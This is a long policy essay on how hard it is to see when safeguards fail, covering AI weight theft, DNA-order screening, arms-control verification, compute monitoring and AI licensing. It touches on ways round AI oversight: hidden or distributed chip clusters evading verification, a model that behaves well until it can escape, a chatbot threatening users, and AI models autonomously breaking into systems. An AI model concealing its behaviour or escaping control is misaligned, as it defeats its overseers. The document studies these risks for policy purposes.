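RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights is the usual standard for judging protection against theft. It describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can cope with cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. According to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, level 5 could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3.

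Anthropic designed its current security standard to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Nation-states and sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and the company says no leading AI developer can reliably stop them. We can therefore infer without a test that the standard would probably fail against a determined state, but nobody outside such a state can easily learn whether it already has.

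A year without any sign that a model's weights were stolen is much better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state. A criminal group wants money, so it will probably demand a ransom or try to sell the weights, while a state can use the model quietly for years.

| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a theft would come to light within a year | 90% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a year without any sign | 0.10 | 0.95 |
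| Chance of a theft: 20% before, then | 2.4% | 19% |

So a clean record is reassuring mainly about the thieves that Anthropic's security was built to stop. It barely changes the estimated risk of theft by others.

Google's network logs held evidence of an insider's theft for about 19 months before the company found it. According to the US Justice Department, the engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Google searched the records of his network activity and found the uploads in December 2023, only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

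Ding took technical knowledge rather than weights, and such knowledge may be even harder to guard. According to a follow-up RAND report, a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation.

A company might also suspect theft if a rival released a model that behaved very much like its own. But the similarity could come from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to that model's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three American agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Because distillation is so common, a similar model is weak evidence that someone stole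 the weights.

Distillation is easier to detect than weight theft because it requires many requests to the victim's own servers. Anthropic counts an attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copied model improves at high-risk tasks. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes off distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities. A successful defence against distillation could therefore push attackers towards weight theft, which the company can't see, and its own figures would show only the drop in distillation.

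A company can test its monitoring by hiring a team to try to take a dummy file as large as the real one. If the team succeeds unnoticed, that is strong evidence of failure. If the monitors catch the team, that is decent evidence that they would also catch a criminal group of similar skill. But no hired team has the resources of a major intelligence service, so the test can show that the defences are too weak to stop a state, but not that they are strong enough.

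### Ordering DNA to see who ships it

Companies that make DNA to order, rather than AI companies, operate the last safeguard. Someone who learns about a dangerous virus from a model will probably still need physical DNA to make it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from these companies. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is.

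When screening misses a dangerous order, the company makes the DNA, ships it and gets paid, and the customer doesn't complain. In the company's records, the sale looks like thousands of others. So few people attempt an attack with synthetic DNA that a year without one is almost no evidence of whether screening works.

Covert orders can reveal whether DNA providers' screening works. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by post. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) provides much stronger evidence. It reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that the researchers had ordered with the FBI's knowledge.

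The providers could reasonably reply that selling such fragments was legal, so there was little non-compliance to report. The mechanism still failed, because companies that followed the rules sent pieces of a pandemic virus to a customer who should have prompted questions.

The other important test was of the software that does the comparing. AI tools for designing proteins can rewrite a known toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein might still work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues generated more than 70,000 such variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The weakest program missed more than three quarters of them. After the researchers worked with the software's developers on a fix, the programs caught, on average, 97%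 of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

These figures come from computer predictions, because the team didn't make any of the proteins. Some of the variants that went undetected would probably have been harmless. The 3% applies to designs from the tools the researchers had, and may not hold as design tools improve.

Software can catch 97% of disguised toxins even though 36 of 38 providers shipped pieces of a well-known virus, because the two studies tested different things. The *Science* study measured how well the programs recognise a sequence. The covert orders tested everything a provider does, including whether it screens the order, follows up warnings and checks the customer. Better software doesn't help if a provider doesn't use it or ignores its warnings.

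Before Wittmann and colleagues ran their test, the software's weakness to redesigned toxins was in practice a silent failure, because no provider could have found it in its sales records. It became test-dependent once the researchers had the variants and the cooperation of the software's developers, who largely repaired it within months. This was possible because the researchers had permission to look for the weakness and a safe way to report it. They kept the most sensitive details out of the published paper and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to decide who may see them, so that other testers can build on the work without giving those details to an attacker.

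Outside testers may not discover that a safeguard is missing from a system they aren't allowed to test. During the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were missing from the contractor platforms, bounty hunters and government experts, some of them very skilled, were allowed to attack the same filters elsewhere. To find the gap, one of them would have needed a contractor's login and permission to test those platforms.

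## Would anyone notice if a ban, a licence or an export control failed?

Arms inspectors depend on access as much as those testers did, because a treaty determines where they may look. Their chances of detecting a violation also depend on the signs it produces, such as heat, radioactive gas or unusual demand for electricity. Arms control includes a treaty with no inspectors, one whose inspectors looked in the wrong places, and one whose violations can be detected from another continent.

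### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from Britain's draft, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. When the treaty came into force on March 27, 1975, the Soviet Union was more than three years into a massive expansion of its own programme, which its leaders had approved at the end of 1971.

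Much of the programme was hidden inside Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999) reports in *Nuclear blindness* that it had 52 sites, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. The system probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Outsiders had little chance of noticing, because much of the equipment for growing anthrax can also make vaccines.

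In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. The outbreak was good evidence of a violation, but the story about the meat gave anyone who preferred not to believe it another explanation.

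The treaty had been in force for fourteen and a half years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992, under American pressure. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Even specialists disagree about what the programme achieved. Davis writes that long-range missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985, while Leitenberg says that no evidence of such warheads has emerged.

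The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but until 1971 American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow the false story that it continued in secret. Leitenberg thinks Soviet agents never managed to locate this supposed programme. Meanwhile, the West failed for years to confirm a real Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff. Since a search could find nothing whether or not a programme existed, finding nothing was very weak evidence that a country was obeying the treaty.

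### The other three quarters of Tuwaitha

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared. Those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne, who led one of the later inspections (*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992).

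Pierre Goldschmidt, the agency's head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that inspectors verified that a country's declarations were correct but tacitly assumed they were complete. A country with a secret programme in buildings it had not declared could pass as easily as a country without one, so a pass was almost no evidence about whether a secret programme existed (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

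On April 3, 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear weapons material and admit inspectors. The first team arrived in May and found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed the site had needed a huge supply of electricity. Veterans of America's wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' photographs, and new intelligence pointed to a method of enriching uranium with giant magnets. Weeks later, inspectors who had been refused entry to a military camp climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by the back, and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment. On July 7 Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

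The programme was producing detectable signs before the war, but routine inspections didn't cover Tarmiya. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and allow them to take environmental samples in more places. By December 1999 the board had approved protocols for 46 countries, but only eight were in force.

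### North Korea's small explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so a monitoring network can detect it without the tester's permission.

North Korea announced on October 3, 2006 that it would test a nuclear bomb, and did so on October 9. More than 20 seismic stations in the network run by CTBTO recorded the explosion, one of them as far away as South America. Governments had an automatic estimate of its time, location and magnitude in less than two hours, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. The network was only 60% operational then, according to CTBTO's *DPRK nuclear tests*.

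Airborne radioactivity proved that the explosion was nuclear. American analysts found radioactive debris in air samples from October 11, and two weeks after the test a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected an increase in radioactive xenon. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* quotes the US Director of National Intelligence, who put the yield at less than a kiloton. Other countries' first tests had ranged from about 9 to 60 kilotons. North Korea's later tests were easier to detect. *Current topics*, from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), puts the 2013 test at about 5 kilotons and reports that 94 seismic stations recorded it.

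Much smaller explosions can still go undetected. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. But it can identify nuclear tests only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and CTBTO (2026) said that these events were far too small for it to assess their cause from that data alone. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it needs nine more ratifications.

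### What a training run gives off

Training one of the largest AI models resembles enriching uranium more than growing anthrax, because it takes a lot of specialised equipment and electricity. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that it takes 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. A government that wanted to verify a pause could therefore look for the chips, the power they draw and the buildings that house them.

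The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Countries would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, into monitored facilities.

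A rough calculation shows why the limit on clusters is so low. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification problem into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, so inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. If inspectors couldn't tell what a known data centre was doing, its operator could switch it off while they watched.

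Hidden chips are harder, and the difficulty depends on how many are in one place.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

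Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records have a similar limit, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100 chips. These results also assume that nobody is hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately concealed it, though the larger would be difficult to hide.

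Sales records help, because they don't depend on what a building looks like. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They also reviewed eight verification proposals, which focused more on the misuse of monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. This is close to the IAEA's mistake in Iraq, because even a perfect inspection of every declared data centre would reveal almost nothing about the undeclared ones.

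### When fewer chips are enough

A verification system that works today could stop working even if no country gets better at hiding, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips, which satellites would probably find. The table shows how long it would take before 1,000 chips were enough.

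| Annual fall in the computing power needed | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The slowest rate comes from data for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that ten-fold or more is possible but calls all the estimates incredibly uncertain. But the table may be too pessimistic. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a small hidden cluster would benefit less than these averages imply.

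Scher and colleagues propose slowing the trend by banning research that makes AI more capable. Such a ban would be harder to verify than a cap on training, because researchers can develop new ideas without large, easily detected data centres. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This might work while only a few people can advance the field, but it would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

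Developers could also split one training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres can supply. They recommend tracking chips instead of buildings. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a distributed project. If physical evidence becomes harder to detect, verification would depend partly on insiders like Pasechnik coming forward.

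Some supporters of a deal with China think it could tolerate a few hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a July 2026 proposal under which each side would send auditors to the other's licensed data centres, and the United States could be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so the other 1.5% would be about 17,000. If each matched an H100, together they could exceed Scher and colleagues' cap in two days. But Plan A lets development continue in the open, and Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about it, report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is probably right, since the covert project would have about 65 times fewer chips. The argument would not apply under a complete halt, because there would be no open projects to stay ahead of the covert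 one.

The timing of detection also matters more for AI than it did in Iraq, where inspectors could destroy the magnets they found. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, and Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that needed tens of thousands to train. Once a dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors who found the data centre a week after training finished would have excellent evidence of the violation but could no longer reverse it.

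A pause by one country would fail much more visibly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anyone could see that the company had caught up once it released its next model.

### Export controls and the missing million

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some failures of these controls are visible, because prosecutors announce smuggling cases and analysts can compare how much computing power each country has.

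The number of smuggling cases is hard to interpret because, like the number of incident reports in California, it depends on how hard someone looks. Barnett also notes that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that investigators use to trace others. Epoch AI's count is more informative. China's 1.12 million chips are about 5.5% of the world total, so everyone else has about 17 times as many. Even if all of the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips had gone to China, its share would be only about 10%. So if the production figures are right, smuggling has not closed the gap. The count isn't enough to tell how much of the gap the controls caused, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them.

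A gap in chips also doesn't translate simply into a gap between models. Suppose each side's largest training runs are in proportion to its chips. China would then match a foreign model once the computing power needed to train it had fallen 17-fold. That would take about two and a half years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, 15 months at 10-fold and eight months at 60-fold. Scher and colleagues' figure of six months is closest to the last. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which could also have shortened the delay.

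If the controls keep Chinese developers eight months behind, the risk of catastrophe might fall because the leading companies feel less hurried and test more carefully. But one of those companies could still cause a catastrophe. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to train models with fewer chips. A second chip industry would make new chips harder to track if governments later wanted a pause, and more efficient training would make hidden projects harder to find.

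Counting chips can't show whether these effects raise or lower risk overall, so the controls could fail to reduce risk without anyone noticing. The closest thing to a test is how companies use their lead. If the controls work as their supporters hope, a leading developer should sometimes postpone a model for safety reasons because no foreign rival is close. If none did so over several years, the controls would probably be giving developers extra time that they weren't using for safety.

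### The patients nobody can name

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before releasing a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*. The regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a drug company can sell it.

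Approval regulation produces feedback only on what the regulator approves. After the FDA approves a drug, doctors can report side effects and researchers can follow thousands of patients. In the terms of partial monitoring, refusing a drug or an AI model returns no signal, so the regulator never learns whether the refusal was right. A personnel manager likewise never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

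Victims of a wrongful approval are also easier to identify than victims of a wrongful refusal. Someone whose liver fails after taking a new drug has a medical record and perhaps a lawyer. If the FDA needlessly refuses a drug that would have saved one in every hundred patients with a heart condition, even the families of those who die can't tell which deaths the drug would have prevented. People harmed by delay do sometimes protest, as AIDS activists did outside the FDA in 1988, but those activists knew that they were ill and which drugs they wanted. Someone who would have benefited from a discovery made with a refused AI model doesn't know that there was anything to ask for.

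This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of being safe and saving 1,000 lives a year, and a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people before the regulator withdraws it. Another year of trials would show whether it is safe. On average, waiting would prevent 100 deaths but allow 900 that the drug would have prevented, so the regulator should approve it now. But if the public blames the regulator only for deaths it can trace to a decision, the regulator can avoid a 10% chance of scandal by waiting.

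A regulator can sometimes learn whether it was right to refuse a product from a country that made the opposite choice. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer held up approval of the sedative thalidomide while doctors in West Germany and Britain prescribed it to pregnant women, thousands of whom had babies with severe deformities. Those births showed everyone that the FDA had been right to be cautious. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries long approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did before they tightened their standards, so there were other chances to compare.

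### Why a model is harder to license than a molecule

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation yet exist in AI. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so regulators can combine thousands of people's experiences. But customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, so the regulator may never see the version that causes harm. Regulators also would not be sure how much they could infer about one model from an incident with another.

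Drug regulators also mostly know what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger, and researchers have standard ways to measure it and estimate its probability. There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to what happened before the 2008 crisis, when financial supervisors' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

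Refusing to approve a drug also removes most of the danger, because people then don't use it. But someone could still steal a refused AI model, or its developer could go on using it internally, as Anthropic does with Model 2. A licence that covered only public release could therefore fail while every refusal looked like a success. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, which would bring back the problem of hidden data centres.

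Even visible feedback needs someone to collect it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. American bank regulators employ more than 60,000 examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that licensing AI is impossible. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no power to block a new drug. They began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, having learned partly from crises. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is a poor model for the most severe AI risks, since the first crisis might be hard to recover from.

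### How much caution does irreversible harm justify?

The best defence of a cautious AI regulator is that wrongly approving a model is a larger error than wrongly refusing one, and harder to correct. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can approve it the next year. A drug regulator can withdraw a drug it wrongly approved, but an AI regulator can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

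Suppose the drug in the earlier example were instead an AI model that would save 1,000 lives in the coming year if it is safe and kill a million people if it isn't. If another year of testing would certainly reveal the danger, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.1%. So the bias towards caution that leads to deaths with drugs could save lives with a model like this.

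The argument depends on how well the tests work, though. If a year of testing would catch only one dangerous model in ten, the chance of catastrophe must exceed about 1% for waiting to be worthwhile. If the tests would catch none, the delay leads to 1,000 deaths and prevents nothing, unless the regulator uses the year for something else, such as better defences. Needless restriction is also irreversible for the people who die during the delay. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that imagining the end of the world is not enough to justify the strictest possible rule. Otherwise a regulator could refuse any model for which someone can imagine a frightening enough scenario.

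The risk of irreversible harm can justify refusing a model on weak evidence of danger, but a regulator can't use that risk to tell when its standard has become too strict. The best evidence would probably come from a similar model on sale in another country. If millions of people used that model for two years without serious harm, the refusal would start to look like a mistake, at least for dangers that would have appeared by then.

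Carpenter and Ezell point out that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because the harm could spread across borders, but that regulators learn less when every country has the same rules. If West Germany and Britain had held back thalidomide as the FDA did, thousands of children would have escaped injury, but the FDA might never have found out that it was right.

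## Does the visibility of failure decide which policies survive?

The thalidomide births gave the FDA public proof that its caution had been right. Few preventive policies get such proof, yet politicians decide every year whether to keep funding them. Their decisions depend partly on what voters notice. Political scientists have measured this influence for natural disasters, which are common enough to allow comparisons between thousands of places.

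### Votes for relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, for almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after federal spending there had risen. They compared each county with itself in other elections and removed national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or loyalty to one party, don't distort the result.

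Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Overall, an extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

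Preparedness spending saved much more than it cost, though. An extra 1% of spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, or about $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar when they included later years, discounted for interest and for defences wearing out. The margin of error is wide, with a plausible range of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar for the next cycle, but even $1.60 is a good return. An additional dollar would probably save less than the average one, since governments are likely to fund the most urgent projects first.

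The data only partly support the obvious explanation, that voters can see a relief cheque but not the damage that a levee prevented. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, even though anyone can see a crew clearing debris after a storm. They also ignored large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice than small ones. They may prefer direct payments to public works of any kind. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this properly because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

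In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people who distrust the government. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. In real elections, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

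These findings are compatible with the election results. The survey told people what a governor had spent, but most voters never hear about a new flood wall. They do hear about relief, because it follows a disaster already in the news. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits of preparedness, rather than to inexperience with disasters. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

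### Abolishing the programmes that work

In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. According to Healy and Malhotra, the programme received some of the credit for limiting the damage.

The better a precaution works, the less need for it anyone can see. People call this the *preparedness paradox*, and the dispute over the Y2K bug is one example. The paradox can make good programmes unpopular, and can even lead a legislature to abolish them more often than bad ones.

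Suppose the chance of some disaster is 10% a year. A good programme cuts it to 2%, and a useless one leaves it unchanged. If the legislature abolishes any programme that goes ten years without a disaster, because the programme no longer seems necessary, it will abolish 82% of the good programmes and 35% of the useless ones. The other useless programmes will have had a disaster, and disasters tend to bring in money. Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

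With rarer disasters, the same rule would hardly distinguish between good and bad programmes. If an AI policy might halve a 2% annual risk of disaster, the legislature would abolish it 90% of the time if it worked and 82% of the time if it didn't. Its survival would then probably depend on how much it costs and who complains.

A policy can also survive because nobody tests it. Officials have a reason to avoid testing their programmes, since without a test they have no bad results to explain. But bad results don't necessarily end a policy either. American airport screening survived the news that testers had got past it in 67 of 70 attempts. Healy and Malhotra treat airport security as the exception to their rule because it is highly visible, unlike most preparedness. Passengers see the guards and scanners, though they can't see how many bombs get through.

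### How much evidence should a costly rule need?

If years without incidents provide so little evidence about whether a policy works, legislators need some other basis for deciding which AI rules to adopt. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of danger legislators should ask for first.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), written by 17 researchers during the fight over California's SB 1047, argues that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, because laws based on a poor understanding of a danger may do more harm than good. It calls for studies of *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, blocking those answers protects almost nobody and inconveniences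 honest users.

One of the 17, Arvind Narayanan, makes a fuller case with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They also think restrictions could backfire. If a government relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, one leaked model could undo the policy, and the country may have neglected its other defences.

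The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) gives a historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, nobody could have measured what the country was missing.

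The main reply comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that the existing evidence is biased towards dangers that are easy to study and have happened before, though it doesn't object to evidence itself. AI companies also control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Left alone, companies have reason not to record such problems at all, since lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a hazard could later lose them a lawsuit.

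Casper and colleagues also point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch. The example is imperfect because there was also evidence of danger. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against the launch, and managers overrode them. But if the good record made such warnings easier to dismiss, as Casper and colleagues suggest, that supports the related point that people tend to give a clean record too much weight.

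They add that industries have asked for more proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against its campaign, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since demanding proof would have been a good response to the restrictions on encryption.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Process rules would help governments learn more, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. Of the 15 process rules they list, they counted nine fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States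 in February 2025. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

The two sides mostly agree that policy should gather evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for transparency, incident reports and an early-warning system, and Narayanan and Kapoor call evidence gathering a "first-rate goal". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) went further towards the critics by counting simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harms. But in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

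They still disagree about what to do if the process rules turn up nothing. The answer should depend on whether the danger would leave signs before a catastrophe. If chatbots were causing a wave of fraud, victims would complain, so a legislator can reasonably ask for evidence of fraud before regulating it. If a model behaved well until it had a chance to escape, years of monitoring might find nothing, and a legislator who insisted on evidence of harm might not get it until the catastrophe. But people who want restrictions against this second kind of danger should say in advance what finding would persuade them that the restrictions were unnecessary. Otherwise, they could defend the restrictions forever.

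### The measurable and the important

A government that prefers policies whose failures it can see may work on the wrong problems. Casper and colleagues describe how this happens in AI research. Developers can easily spot a model that says hateful things about a group of people, and train it to stop. The model may still associate that group with worse qualities in subtler ways, which get less attention because they are harder to measure. Airport security may be a political example, since Healy and Malhotra suggest that it gets too much attention because voters notice it.

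Suppose a legislature can afford one of two programmes, each costing $500 million a year. One prevents $800 million of fraud a year, which analysts can measure. The other has a 20% chance of cutting the annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, and otherwise does nothing. That cut would be worth $5 billion a year, so the programme's expected benefit is $1 billion a year. It is the better choice, but in most years it will look like a waste of money. A legislature that chose by visible results would pick the fraud programme.

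The best reply to this objection is that the legislature can keep the silent programme and pay to test it. With a perfect test, the legislature would continue the programme only if it worked, which would raise the expected net gain from $500 million a year to $900 million. The test would therefore be worth up to $400 million a year.

The reply depends on how good the test is. Suppose the test identified every useless programme but also failed half of the working ones. A legislature that abolished whatever failed would have an expected gain of $450 million, slightly less than one that never tested. For some policies, no good test exists. A company can hire a team to try to steal a dummy model, but nobody can observe the same world both with and without an export control. Ruling out every such policy would mean assuming that the least measurable dangers are also the smallest, and there is no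 reason to believe that. It is fair, however, to require a stronger argument for an untestable policy, and to prefer a testable alternative when the expected benefits are close.

### What the July attack changed

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe the attack on Hugging Face as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that the attack had only been a matter of time (Toner, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). If she was right, the danger was about as great in June, before everyone could see it, as it was in August.

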